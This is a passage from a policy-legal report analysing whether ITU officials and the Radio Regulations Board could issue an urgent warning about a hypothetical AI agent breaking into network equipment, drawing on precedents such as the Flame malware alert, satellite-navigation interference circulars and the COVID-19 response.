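4. The danger is exceptional, urgent and cannot wait for the Council.
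5. The chair reports to the Council's members after the decision, so they do not have to approve it first.

The first step is secure because No. 149 names both external relations and public information. It excludes administrative, financial, information-system and technical-cooperation matters that belong exclusively to one Sector or to the General Secretariat, but on the natural reading, that exclusion does not apply to those two subjects. A Bureau director could not easily argue that network security belongs to one Sector and is therefore outside the Committee's remit.

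The second step is less certain. "Public information" could mean press releases, publications and general publicity. A circular letter to 194 governments is not publicity, and it need not be public. It may not count as "external relations" either, since member states are part of the ITU. No. 107 of the Convention suggests that "external relations" means dealings with outsiders, because it gives the Committee the job of coordinating the ITU's representation at other organisations' conferences.

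Bogdan-Martin could largely avoid this objection by publishing the warning on the ITU's website when she sent the letter. The warning would then clearly be public information, and it would reach network operators without waiting for a ministry to pass it on. But whoever is running the agent could read it too, so publishing the warning may be more dangerous than sending only the letter, even though it has a better legal basis.

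### Is No. 109 only about internal management?

The third step is the most open to dispute. No. 149 describes the Committee as "an internal management team", and the Committee's recorded business fits that description. A government could argue that No. 109 was meant to break deadlocks over budgets and staff, not to let one official warn the world about a danger.

The later debate about the Committee supports this view up to a point. In the 2006 proposals that ITU published, European countries wanted to abolish the Committee, which would also have removed No. 109. They also wanted the Bureau directors to be appointed instead of elected. A Secretary-General with clear authority over colleagues needs no special rule for overruling them, so the proposal treated the Committee as a way of managing five officials who each have their own mandate. Arab states defended the Committee. *Functioning of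 the Coordination Committee*, a paper from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional organisation of governments, also defended it and found that it was working well. APT later recorded that the 2010 conference left the treaty provisions on the Committee unchanged.

The wording of No. 109 is broader than that history. It refers to "matters" without limiting them to internal ones, and No. 149 includes two outward-facing subjects in the Committee's remit. The duty to explain the decision to the Council's 48 governments also makes more sense for decisions with consequences outside the ITU. But this is not conclusive, because the Council supervises the ITU's management and would want to hear about a serious internal dispute too.

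A better reply does not depend on how far No. 109 extends. In the 2005 comments, ITU's two most senior officials described the Committee as "not a decisional body". If they were right, the Committee only advises on public information and the Secretary-General decides, so she does not need a majority. If they were wrong and the Committee does decide such matters, No. 109 is the rule for cases where it cannot agree. Either way, a lack of support from her colleagues would not by itself prevent her from sending an alert.

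But by the same reasoning, No. 109 adds little. If the ITU had no power to issue a certain kind of warning, the five officials could not issue it even by unanimous agreement, and it would be very odd if one of them could do so because the other four had refused. No. 109 only removes an obstacle inside the Committee. The authority for the warning has to come from somewhere else, most obviously the Secretary-General's role in publishing information.

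No. 109 sends important matters that are not urgent to the Council, so the chair arguably decides urgent ones in the Council's place and with its powers. That reading would let Bogdan-Martin do what the Council could do under Convention No. 78. Even then, her emergency power can hardly be greater than the Council's, which is limited by the treaties. Under No. 79, the Council needs a majority of member states to fill a gap in them.

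### The ITU's purposes

A Convention clause about a committee cannot expand the ITU's purposes, because the ITU Constitution prevails over the Convention (No. 32). No. 149 also requires the Committee to consider both texts. Governments that regard AI as outside the ITU's purposes would raise this objection first.

The warning in the Friday-evening case would be about network equipment, so it would fall under No. 18 of the Constitution, which covers information "concerning telecommunication matters". The annex to the ITU Constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds "or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems (No. 1012). Routers and switches carry these transmissions, so an attack on them is a telecommunication matter whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. "Intelligence"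 in the definition is an old word for information, so it doesn't support the idea that the ITU was always meant to deal with artificial intelligence.

The case for the Secretary-General acting alone gets weaker as the danger moves away from networks. If the agent were emptying bank accounts, it would be using telecommunication systems, but so does almost everyone who uses a computer. If that were enough, every online crime would be an ITU matter and the ITU's purposes would have no limit, which few governments would accept. A warning that a laboratory had lost control of a model, with no sign yet of any effect on networks, would be hard to defend for the same reason.

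An attack that threatens people through the networks, for example by disabling emergency phone numbers, falls between these cases. No. 17 of the Constitution tasks the ITU with promoting measures for "the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services". This provision makes a warning easier to justify, though it concerns measures that others adopt and does not create an alert service.

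### Sovereignty

The Constitution recognises "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication" (No. 1). A state might argue that the ITU had interfered with that right by announcing that the state's networks were insecure or by pressing the state's operators to act.

The usual reply is that sharing information is not regulation. A ministry that receives a warning can check it, ignore it or order operators to act, and its legal powers do not change. This argument is strong for a notice that describes a type of attack. It is weaker for a notice that names the countries where intrusions have occurred, because customers and investors may react before the government has said anything. Naming a country as the source of the agent would be worse still. In the Friday-evening case, nobody knows who started the incident, and an accusation would be very difficult to withdraw.

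Most of the sovereignty problem therefore comes from details that the first warning could leave out. A network engineer needs to know which equipment is vulnerable and how to recognise an intrusion, but doesn't need a list of victims. An instruction to disconnect equipment is harder to leave out, because disconnection may be the only measure that works. Bogdan-Martin could address the warning to administrations and present disconnection as an option, leaving the decision to the authorities that have the right to make it.

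### Urgency, and reporting afterwards

The fourth step holds easily on Friday evening because No. 109 leaves it to the chair to judge whether the matter is urgent. She does not have to prove urgency before she acts. She would still have to explain her judgement in writing to 48 governments, some of which would know by then whether the danger had been real.

"The next session of the Council" may come before the next yearly session. RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026), a notice from a regional group of communications administrations, reports that the Council's chair convened the August 2026 session at the Secretary-General's request. Its agenda was whether the Plenipotentiary Conference could go ahead in Doha, given the security situation in the region. If a Secretary-General can get a session within a few weeks, a government could argue that No. 109 covers only matters that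 cannot wait that long.

An agent that is already breaking into equipment passes even that stricter test, though a slower danger might not. If a government had evidence that criminals would be able to run such an agent in about two months, the matter would be grave, but there would be time to ask for a session, so No. 109 would probably not apply.

The fifth step is correct but incomplete. No. 109 requires a prompt report but no prior approval. It sets no deadline, but 30 days, the time the Council has to send out summary records of its sessions (No. 81), would be far too long to count as prompt here. Reporting afterwards is also a weaker safeguard for an alert than for most decisions, because the Council can reverse a change in travel policy, for example, but cannot take back a warning that 194 governments have already received. The Secretary-General may take part in the Council's discussion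 of her action but may not vote, and the Council may also meet without her (No. 60).

### The Friday-evening scenario under these powers

Bogdan-Martin would first phone the Deputy Secretary-General and the three Bureau directors. If two of them supported a warning, she would have a majority and would not need No. 109. If three or four opposed it, she could still go ahead under her ordinary power to publish, also citing No. 109 in case that power was not enough.

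It is less clear whether the Secretary-General may decide alone if nobody answers. An "absence of the support of the majority" could include silence. But No. 109 first requires the Committee to try to agree, and the 2002 resolution called for strict application, so she should at least record whom she called and when. She could reasonably stop trying after an hour or two.

The government that asked for the warning could not order her to send it (Constitution No. 150). She would have to judge the evidence herself, with whatever help the engineers could give her by then. She could best defend a notice that described the affected equipment and the signs of an intrusion, and made clear that the records came from one member state and the reports from other countries were second-hand. She could send the Council's members her reasons, and any objections from her colleagues, the same night.

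If the government insisted that the ITU name a suspected culprit or tell every operator to shut down a type of router, the Secretary-General's legal position would be much weaker. Neither demand fits comfortably within a power to publish information, and No. 109 would not supply the missing authority. She could send the factual notice that night and ask the Council's chair to call a session on the government's other demands.

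## What may the Bureau directors and the Radio Regulations Board do alone?

On Friday evening the government might also phone one of the three Bureau directors. Each director has a staff of engineers and can send circular letters, but the Convention gives them less freedom than it gives the Secretary-General. They mostly process and publish what governments send them, and none has an emergency power like hers in No. 109. The radio director and the Radio Regulations Board can publish findings that a government dislikes, but they do so under detailed rules that governments agreed beforehand.

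### The directors' duties

Each director organises the work of one Sector, advises its conferences, drafts its budget and chooses its staff. However, under No. 88 of the ITU Convention, the Secretary-General makes the final decision to appoint or dismiss them. The duties in this table could matter for an alert.

| Duty | Radio | Standards | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process information from governments and prepare it for publication | No. 170 | No. 202 | No. 219 |
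| Exchange data with members and keep databases | No. 178 | No. 203 | No. 220 |
| Help a government that asks | No. 173, on harmful interference | No equivalent | No. 225, on its national networks |

The directors' duty to process information covers only certain kinds of information from governments. The radio director handles what governments send in under the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of frequencies. The other two directors handle what governments send in under the International Telecommunication Regulations or the decisions of particular conferences. In each case, states have already decided to share that kind of information. Neither set of regulations provides for governments to report attacks by AI agents, so an urgent report of one would not obviously qualify.

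The duty to exchange data is not tied to earlier decisions in this way. A director could argue that a technical description of the attacks is data and send it to members that night. But the provisions seem to cover routine files and databases, and directors must arrange publication with the Secretary-General where appropriate. A cautious director would therefore phone Bogdan-Martin before sending anything.

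No. 225 is clearer but covers less. If a ministry asked on Saturday how to protect its routers, the development director could advise it the same day, with help from the other Bureaux. The director could not rely on No. 225 to warn ministries that had not asked, and a ministry unaware of the attacks would have no reason to ask.

### Why the radio director has the strongest case

The director of the Radiocommunication Bureau regularly publishes official conclusions without asking member states to approve each one. A government that wants international recognition for a frequency notifies the Bureau, which checks the notice against the Radio Regulations and the Board's Rules of Procedure. The director publishes a favourable or unfavourable finding and keeps the international register of frequencies (Convention Nos. 171 and 172). The government cannot veto the finding but can ask for a review,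 which goes to the Board if the rules do not settle the matter.

These rules leave the director little discretion. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the record of the Board's meeting from 29 June to 3 July, contains a new rule for frequencies between 275 and 3,000 gigahertz. Because states have not allocated that range to any radio service, the Bureau must always give an unfavourable finding on conformity with the Radio Regulations. The rule also specifies which symbol goes in which column of the register. On 14 July, Mario Maniewicz, the radio director, notified all administrations of the meeting's rule changes in ITU's *Rules of Procedure approved by the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

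No. 173 is closer to what would be needed in an emergency. Under it, when a government complains of harmful interference, the director helps to resolve the case, investigates if necessary and drafts recommendations for the Board. The director does not need the consent of the government whose transmitters are suspected of causing the interference.

The results depend on that government. The United Kingdom had complained of interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, but by July 2026 neither British nor Chinese monitoring could detect any. Italy's FM stations, though, were still disrupting its neighbours' broadcasts, a problem the Board described as long-standing. According to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), Maniewicz had even written to the Italian foreign ministry about it.

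An AI agent that made mobile base stations transmit on the wrong frequencies would probably cause harmful interference, and an affected government could ask the director for help that night. Copying data from routers would not cause such interference, so No. 173 would apply in the Friday-evening case only if the agent also disturbed radio signals.

The Bureau also has little spare capacity. Maniewicz told the Board in March 2026 that the Bureau was taking 14 months to publish requests for satellite coordination, although the rules allow four months. A one-page warning is far less work than a satellite filing, so the backlog is only weak evidence of how fast the staff could react in an emergency.

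### How the Radio Regulations Board works

The Board may have up to 12 members or 6 per cent of the number of member states, whichever is greater (No. 93A of the ITU Constitution). With 194 member states, the limit is 12. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects the members as individuals. They serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and should stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country (No. 98). Nos. 99 and 100 protect them from government instructions and influence, much as Nos. 150 and 151 protect the ITU's officials.

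The Board normally holds up to four meetings a year of up to five days each (Convention No. 145). In practice it holds about three, judging by the dates in ITU's *Approved Minutes (Circular Letters CR)*. Between March 2024 and July 2026, the gaps between meetings ranged from 94 to 136 days.

The Board could meet sooner. No. 145 allows extra meetings and modern means of communication, and getting 12 people into a weekend video call would be much easier than assembling the Council. At least eight members must be present. They try to decide unanimously, and if they fail, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the whole Board, which is also eight (No. 146). If only eight members joined the call, any one of them could block it.

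The Board's rules on late papers make it harder to raise a new issue. A government that wants to respond to another's submission must do so at least 10 days before the meeting. The Board does not consider papers that arrive after a meeting begins unless the circumstances are exceptional. During the March 2026 meeting, Iran's mission in Geneva sent two letters, one to Maniewicz and one to the Secretary-General. The members agreed that the letters contained sensitive information but deferred them to the next meeting, three months later, because the letters did not relate to any agenda item.

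At that next meeting, the Board ruled that two Iranian complaints were outside its mandate. One was about the content of a satellite television channel, and the other was about damage that Iran said the United States and Israel had done to its telecommunication infrastructure. Member states had more freedom to take up the second subject. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, reported in *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026) that the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha had adopted an Iranian proposal for a resolution on that subject.

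The ruling matters for AI because the Board would probably decline to discuss an attack on routers for the same reason. No. 96 of the Constitution lets the Board consider "any other matter" that its Rules of Procedure cannot resolve, but the Board evidently takes this to cover only radio matters. If it covered every telecommunication problem, the Board could have discussed the damaged infrastructure.

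The Board can act fairly quickly on a radio matter when a meeting is near. In March 2026, it told the Bureau to treat Iran as having objected to any other government's frequency filing that might affect Iran, starting from 28 February. This protected Iran's position while it was not sending in its own objections. The decision came within a month of 28 February, but it was an instruction to the Bureau's staff and needed no action from other governments to take effect.

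### Starlink in Iran: more than three years of decisions

A complaint by Iran better shows how fast the Board moves when it needs a government to cooperate. Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, works in Iran without an Iranian licence. No. 18.1 of the Radio Regulations requires a private transmitter to have a licence from the country it is subject to. Resolution 22 requires the government that registered the satellites with the ITU to help stop unlicensed terminals. Here, that is mainly Norway, with the United States listed as an associated government.

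Most of the dates below come from ITU's web page on the case, *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. The date of the October 2023 decision comes from de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20–24 March 2023 | The Board considers Iran's complaint, asks for details and tells the Bureau to remind Norway of the rules |
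| 1 June 2023 | The Bureau writes to Norway, which has not replied by the Board's next meeting |
| 27 October 2023 | The Board asks Norway and the United States to disable the terminals immediately |
| March 2024 | The Board notes that Starlink shows users in Iran a warning, so it apparently knows where they are |
| June 2024 | The Board "strongly" urges both governments to act, but declines for now to publish the case |
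| March 2025 | The Board finds that there is evidence of unauthorised transmissions and orders a draft web page |
| July 2025 | The Board finds an implied duty to use any available means to stop them |
| November 2025 | The Board orders the Bureau to publish the web page |
| March 2026 | The Board finds Norway in breach, and finds that it cannot itself suspend Starlink's frequencies |
| July 2026 | The Board repeats its requests, after neither Norway nor the United States has replied |

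The Board asked for the terminals to be disabled about seven months after its first discussion. It spent much of that time on evidence. Iran first had to show that a terminal could connect from its territory, and then explain how it had tested this and whether the subscription used an Iranian address. An AI emergency would raise similar questions about evidence, and the Board would have to answer them much faster.

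The Board did not cause most of the later delay. It repeated its request at meeting after meeting while Norway and the United States disputed what Resolution 22 required. An alert does not depend on a government complying with a request, so three years would overstate how long the Board would take to issue one.

The web page is a closer comparison, because publishing it required nothing from Norway or the United States. Even so, the Board first refused to publish the case in June 2024 and did not order publication until more than 16 months later. It had waited for explanations from the two governments, and both later expressed concerns about publication. The Board can publish a decision quickly once it is made. ITU's *Summary of decisions of 102nd meeting of the RRB* (2026) was available in English on 7 July, four days after the meeting, and in French on 15 July.

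ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which Iran asked the ITU and the Board for immediate, practical steps. Despite the urgent request, the Board waited until its next regular meeting, which began on 23 March, to take up the case.

The dispute was still open in the autumn of 2026. On 4 October, Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and cited the Board's decisions, according to PressTV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026). The next world radio conference could change the rules, since its agenda includes ways to limit unauthorised terminals, according to Watson's *New research notes added to WRC-27 dossier*. Space Intel Report says the conference will open on 18 October 2027, more than four and a half years after the Board first discussed Iran's complaint.

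### Why the Board could delete one satellite network but not suspend another

At its July 2026 meeting, the Board repeated that it could not suspend Starlink's frequencies, but it ordered the Bureau to delete those of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1. The Bureau had asked China to show that the network was still operating and to identify the satellite in use. It sent two reminders and got no answer.

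The difference came from the rules. No. 13.6 of the Radio Regulations sets out a procedure for removing frequencies that a government no longer uses. The Bureau asks the government for proof of use, and if none arrives, the Board can cancel the entry. The Bureau can begin the inquiry on the basis of reliable information, without waiting for another government to complain. Resolution 22, by contrast, requires governments to cooperate against unlicensed terminals but contains no penalty for those that do not.

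The Board tried to fill this gap by interpretation. In July 2025 it concluded that Resolution 22 implied a duty to disable terminals remotely if the operator could. Norway replied that it would not impose this on the operator without an explicit requirement, and the United States told the Board that it was exceeding its mandate. The Board had good arguments, including evidence that Starlink had already shut off terminals in other countries. But its members' independence did not give them a power that states had left out of the rules.

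### What the radio rules contain and AI rules lack

The radio director and the Board can act without asking governments each time because the governments settled most of the difficult questions beforehand. The Radio Regulations and the Rules of Procedure specify who may complain, what evidence the Bureau may ask for, how long a government has to answer and what happens if it does not. Governments can comment on a draft rule before the Board approves it, and if disagreement continues, the matter goes to the next world radio conference (Constitution No. 95). A government that loses a case should therefore have known about the rule in advance, though it can still dispute how the Board applied it.

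The ITU has no comparable rules for AI. Its only binding regulations are the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (Constitution No. 31), and neither contains a procedure for reporting or judging a dangerous AI system. A director who received the Friday-evening call would have to decide which evidence was good enough and what to call the danger. If a government objected, the director would have no agreed test to cite.

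The Council could not give the Board this job either. Under No. 97, it may add to the Board's duties with the consent of a majority of member states, but only duties concerned with assigning and using frequencies. Sending an alert about hacked routers would not qualify, even if every member state consented.

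## Have ITU officials issued urgent warnings before?

ITU officials have warned the world about a cyber threat even though they had no detailed rules of that kind. In May 2012, apparently without asking member states, they spoke publicly about a spying program called Flame a day after a security company published its findings. Their warnings about interference with satellite navigation took months or years. In the first weeks of COVID-19, the Secretary-General acted within days, but offered governments help rather than a warning.

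### Flame, May 2012

In the spring of 2012, reports from Tehran described a virus that was destroying data on Iranian computers. The ITU asked Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, to investigate. Kaspersky's researchers never found that virus, but while looking for it they found Flame, a program that could record conversations through a computer's microphone, take screenshots and log what the user typed.

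The researchers published their findings on 28 May in Kaspersky Lab's *The Flame*. They thought Flame had been active since at least early 2010 and had probably infected thousands of computers, mainly in the Middle East. They concluded by elimination that a state was behind it, because Flame did not steal money and was far more complex than anything activists had written. They found nothing in the code that pointed to a particular state.

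The ITU based its warning on this one company's analysis. Two other groups, CrySyS Lab and Iran's national cybersecurity team, had described the same program under other names, so there was little doubt that Flame existed, but the judgement of how dangerous it was came largely from Kaspersky.

It is unclear who at the ITU decided to issue the warning. On 29 May, the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, Marco Obiso, told Reuters that the planned notice was "the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out" (*International Telecommunications Union to issue warning to member nations*). Obiso was on the staff of the Development Bureau by the following year, if not earlier. Hamadoun Touré, then Secretary-General, commented in a press release on 31 May. There is no public record of a formal decision by Touré or by the Bureau's director.

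The ITU's justification for its authority was weak. *United Nations views Flame as cybersecurity opportunity* (McCullagh, 2012) reports that an ITU spokesman traced the mandate to a 2005 UN summit in Tunisia, where world leaders had made the ITU "sole facilitator" for building confidence and security in information technology. A facilitator helps others cooperate, which is a more limited role than issuing warnings. The Secretary-General's power to publish information would have been a better basis.

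Obiso spoke a day after Kaspersky published, and the press release followed two days later. But those intervals don't include the investigation. Touré told the BBC that the ITU had been following the threat since May, so its officials had some time to prepare, and they had a finished analysis before they said anything. In the AI scenario, they would have only a first report on the Friday evening.

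#### Did the ITU send the confidential notice?

Obiso described a confidential notice to member states. According to Kaspersky Lab (2012), the ITU was going to alert governments through ITU-IMPACT, a cybersecurity partnership that 142 countries had joined. There is no known copy of such a notice and no known confirmation that it went out.

Later references to an ITU "alert" do not settle the question. GBH's *Flame Virus Fuels Political Heat Over Cyber Threats* (2012) describes an alert that stressed global collaboration and had the personal backing of Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head. Both details match the 31 May press release. Fidler's *Recent Developments and Revelations Concerning Cybersecurity and Cyberspace* (2012) also mentions an alert, but relies on a news story about Obiso's remarks.

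The press release was not much use as a warning because it contained nothing about how to find or stop Flame. In it, ITU (2012) called for international cooperation and then devoted two paragraphs to its own conference in Dubai that October, where Kaspersky Lab would be a partner and its chief executive would give a keynote speech. Two US government teams, ICS-CERT and US-CERT, gave more practical advice, telling organisations to update their antivirus software and to keep industrial control systems off the internet and separate from office networks.

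Nothing suggests that member states approved the press release or the planned notice, and three days would have been too short for any of the formal procedures. The 142 countries in ITU-IMPACT had at least agreed to join a network through which they could receive such information.

#### How experts and governments reacted

Several experts thought the ITU had exaggerated. Jeff Moss, a well-known hacker who advised the US government, told Reuters that the ITU and Kaspersky were "over-reacting". Marcus Carey of the security company Rapid7 complained that people now called every new piece of malware the worst ever.

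They had a point. Obiso had said that Flame, which stole information, was a much more serious threat than Stuxnet, which had reportedly wrecked more than 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment facilities. He also warned that attackers could use Flame against critical infrastructure. Kaspersky's researchers had said that Flame's operators could add tools for attacking industrial equipment, but had seen no sign that the operators were targeting any particular industry. Obiso's warning was defensible, but it was based on the most alarming interpretation of the evidence.

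Other critics thought the ITU had political motives. Carr (2012), in *Flame, Russia and the ITU*, argued that Russia and the ITU both wanted a treaty on cyber warfare and were using Flame to promote one. He pointed to Kaspersky Lab's licences for work involving Russian state secrets. The licences are evidence of a relationship with the Russian government, but Carr offered no direct evidence that the company had distorted its findings. Still, it was easy to suspect the ITU's motives because its leaders had recently been calling for a treaty to deal with state-sponsored malware (Talking Points Memo, *Why The U.N. Cares So Much About Flame Malware*).

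The press release also came out at a bad time, on 31 May, the same day that a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing at which both parties opposed giving the ITU more control over the internet. James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought a UN agency could in principle take on cybersecurity, but told McCullagh that "nobody trusts the ITU". Obiso replied to the critics that the ITU was not interested in geopolitics and that Kaspersky's nationality had nothing to do with its role.

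The US government's direct response was more muted. The Department of Homeland Security said only that it knew about the malware and was assessing its possible effect on the United States.

Touré then made matters worse with an embarrassing and avoidable comment about who was behind Flame. In BBC's *Flame*, an interview about a week after the discovery, he said that the ITU had no mandate to judge who was responsible, but added, "I don't suspect that the US is behind it." According to the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, *The Washington Post* reported on 19 June that US agencies and Israel's military had developed Flame together.

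The publicity reached the attackers too. By 8 June there were reports that some of the servers controlling Flame had sent infected computers a command to delete all traces of it. Kaspersky's publication probably contributed more to this than anything the ITU said. A public AI alert could similarly prompt whoever runs an agent to destroy the evidence.

Member states did not visibly punish the ITU. When the Council reviewed a report on the ITU's cybersecurity work in June 2013, some members asked about the relationship with IMPACT, and many others praised the help that countries had received. According to the summary in ITU (2013), the Council then took note of the report, which Doreen Bogdan-Martin, now Secretary-General, had presented. The summary does not mention Flame, so it does not show that the Council endorsed the warning.

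### The satellite-navigation circular, July 2022

Aircraft and ships find their position from satellite signals, which are faint and easy to disrupt. Jamming drowns out the signals, and spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. By 2022, the Radiocommunication Bureau had received many reports of aircraft losing these signals or giving pilots misleading information. One aircraft manufacturer counted 10,843 cases of interference in 2021, about 30 a day, mostly in the Middle East.

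In March 2022, the Radio Regulations Board decided to warn member states about harmful interference to satellite navigation receivers and told the Bureau to send a circular letter. The Bureau had first reported the problem to the 2019 world radio conference, and later reported cases to the Board under No. 13.2 of the Radio Regulations. Maniewicz, the radio director, signed the letter, ITU's *Prevention of harmful interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service Receivers* (2022), on 8 July, more than three months after the Board's decision.

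The ITU also issued its warning later than other agencies. Goward, who heads a foundation that campaigns for reliable navigation signals, pointed out that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had issued a similar warning in 2020 and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 2021. The circular's list of extra protective measures came from ICAO, which had sent it to governments almost two years earlier.

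The Bureau sent the circular to the administrations of all member states and asked them to inform their operators. Governments did not approve the text beforehand. The Bureau mostly reminded them of obligations they had already accepted, and it did not identify any country as the culprit. It also quoted Article 48 of the Constitution, under which states keep their freedom over military radio but must, so far as possible, take measures to prevent harmful interference.

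The slow pace is only weak evidence of how the Bureau would behave in an emergency, because the problem had gone on for years and the Bureau was dealing with individual complaints in the meantime. But the interference was already affecting passenger flights, and the Bureau still took at least 14 weeks to send a three-page letter that the Board had ordered.

### The joint statement with ICAO and IMO, March 2025

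By early 2025 the interference had spread, and the Bureau was reporting persistent cases in the Middle East, around the Baltic Sea and on the Korean Peninsula. The heads of the ITU, ICAO and IMO issued a joint statement dated 17 March 2025. Each agency had issued similar warnings before, but this was their first joint warning, according to *UN agencies denounce GNSS interference* (Goward, 2025).

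The ITU announced it eight days later in *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025). It is unclear how long the three secretariats spent drafting it. They addressed it to governments but also published it, so airlines and shipping companies could read it. There is no sign that member states approved the text. Like the circular, it named no offender and asked states to follow rules that already bound them, so Bogdan-Martin needed little authority to sign it.

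The interference got worse. In the second quarter of 2025 it affected more than 10,000 ships, eight times as many as in the first quarter, according to ESA's *No signal left behind* (2026). In August 2026 Poland's telecommunications institute recorded major disruption along the country's northern coast on 63 per cent of days, according to Parsonson's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast* (2026).

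These figures show that the appeal did not stop the people causing the interference, but not whether the warning helped anyone prepare for it, for example by keeping older navigation equipment in service. The main purpose of an AI alert would be to help possible victims protect themselves, so it could succeed even if the attacker ignored it.

#### The Board names Russia and Israel

The Radio Regulations Board has been much more direct than the ITU's staff. In March 2025, the month of the joint statement, it concluded that measurements had traced interference in the Baltic region to Russian territory. In July it found that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a web page that collects the Board's decisions. The Board added that a war between two countries did not excuse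 them from their duties to other countries.

Russia did not comply. By the Board's meeting in March 2026, the interference was also affecting mobile phone services, and Latvia had still received no reply to its reports.

The Board had more success when it named Israel. In late 2024, after a complaint from Jordan, it asked the Bureau to invite Israel to stop any interference from its territory. Israel initially said it could find no matching source. The Bureau brought Israel, Jordan and Egypt together in July 2025, and Israel pledged to transmit only when there was an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. By the Board's November meeting, there had been no further complaints.

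The web page took months to produce. The Board ordered it in March 2025 to inform the public. It reviewed a draft in July and asked for improvements, and thanked the Bureau for publishing it in November. The Bureau's staff could presumably have put up a page of existing decisions in a day or two, but they waited for the Board's instruction and then for its comments.

UN bodies have continued to make such appeals. Euronews reported one in September 2026, in *Radio frequencies vital to Earth observation must be guarded, UN says*.

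### COVID-19, March and April 2020

When lockdowns began in March 2020, people moved their work and schooling online, which heavily strained telephone and internet networks. On 23 March, 12 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, the ITU launched a website where regulators and companies could share ways to keep networks running (UN News, 2020).

Zhao, then Secretary-General, took responsibility for the decision. In *ITU Secretary-General Houlin Zhao's statement on the launch of a global platform* (Zhao, 2020), he said he had told his team to adapt an existing ITU platform "without any delay". Using an existing platform let him present the work as a continuation of what the ITU already did. There is no sign that he sought member states' approval. The Coordination Committee has no recorded meeting from those weeks, so he seems not to have formally consulted his senior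 colleagues either.

ITU's *How can ICT regulators respond to COVID-19?* reports that regulators from every region later used the site to exchange advice. The speed is encouraging, but Zhao did not have to judge a disputed danger. Everyone knew about the pandemic, and a government that disliked the site could ignore it.

The ITU's work on health messages came closer to an alert. On 20 April, 40 days after WHO's declaration, WHO and ITU (2020) announced that, with UNICEF's support, they would work with telecommunication companies to text health advice directly to people. They planned to start in Asia and the Pacific and eventually reach billions of people who had no internet access.

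WHO supplied the medical knowledge, and the ITU provided its connection to the phone companies. Eight days after the announcement, WHO published its *COVID-19 message library* (2020), a five-page set of texts and voice messages for countries to translate and adapt. The two agencies could make their joint call without prior approval from member states, but delivering each message still depended on national authorities and companies. The 40 days cover an entire project, so they are a poor guide to how quickly the ITU could pass on a single warning.

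### Cyber and AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

It is not clear whether the ITU has warned its members about any specific cyber or AI incident since the start of 2025. The official warnings about the PHP flaws came from national agencies and the EU.

Warning of particular attacks is not a prominent part of the ITU's cybersecurity work. In its 2025 report to the Council, the ITU still organised that work under the five headings of a programme Touré launched in 2007: legal measures, technical measures, organisational structures, training and international cooperation. Under these headings, staff help countries draft laws and set up national response teams. An alert could fit under technical measures or cooperation, but the programme does not require one.

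Member states have also set limits on the ITU's cybersecurity work. In the 2014 version of Resolution 130, quoted by Global Partners Digital (2018), they told the ITU to concentrate on the technical and development sides of cybersecurity and to stay out of how states apply legal or policy principles on national defence and national security. A government that had built malware like Flame could cite that text to object to a warning about it. The ITU could answer that describing the malware is technical, but it would have trouble saying the same about guessing who wrote it.

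### When did officials move fast?

The times in this table run from different starting points, because the record does not show when officials first heard of each danger.

| Case | Where the evidence came from | Who decided | Time taken | State named as responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, 2012 | Kaspersky Lab | ITU officials; no record of who gave final approval | 1 day from Kaspersky's publication to the interview, 3 to the press release | None |
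| Navigation circular, 2022 | An aircraft manufacturer and reports to the Bureau | Radio Regulations Board | More than 3 months from the Board's instruction | None |
| Joint statement, 2025 | Reports of interference in several regions | Heads of the ITU, ICAO and IMO | 8 days from its date to the press release; drafting time unknown | None |
| Board decisions, 2024–26 | Affected governments and radio measurements | Radio Regulations Board | Taken at regular meetings, about four months apart | Russia and Israel |
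| Network platform, 2020 | Public knowledge | Secretary-General | 12 days from the declaration of a pandemic | Not relevant |
| Health messages, 2020 | WHO | WHO and the ITU | 40 days from the declaration of a pandemic | Not relevant |

The navigation circular was slow even though the danger was technical, the evidence came from outside the ITU and officials could avoid naming a state. Those three conditions are therefore not enough to produce a quick warning.

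The Flame case suggests that officials can also act quickly when the danger is political. Obiso and Touré both said that a state had probably built the program, when many people already suspected the United States and Israel, but neither accused anyone. In these cases, only the Board named a country as the source of the problem, and it did so at its ordinary meetings after other governments complained.

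All the warnings, fast and slow, used outside evidence, which is unsurprising because the ITU has no large intelligence or security operation of its own. The choice of source therefore matters a great deal. With Flame, the ITU publicly relied on one company, and critics attacked the warning by attacking the company.

The number of people who had to agree explains the speed better. Obiso could give an interview and Zhao could instruct his staff, but the circular and the web page had to pass between the Bureau and a part-time Board. Urgency probably also mattered, because Flame and the pandemic were new, while the interference had been going on for years. With so few cases, the two explanations are hard to separate. Officials may also have considered other warnings and decided against them, which would leave little public trace.

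Flame is the closest precedent for the Friday-evening request, and it suggests that ITU officials may be able to issue a warning without member states' approval. Officials went public within days, without known approval from member states, and the Council did not visibly object a year later. But the 2012 press release lacked a description of the attack that engineers could use. Bogdan-Martin's staff would have to produce one that night from one government's records.

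## Could staff pass on an alert written by a government or another agency?

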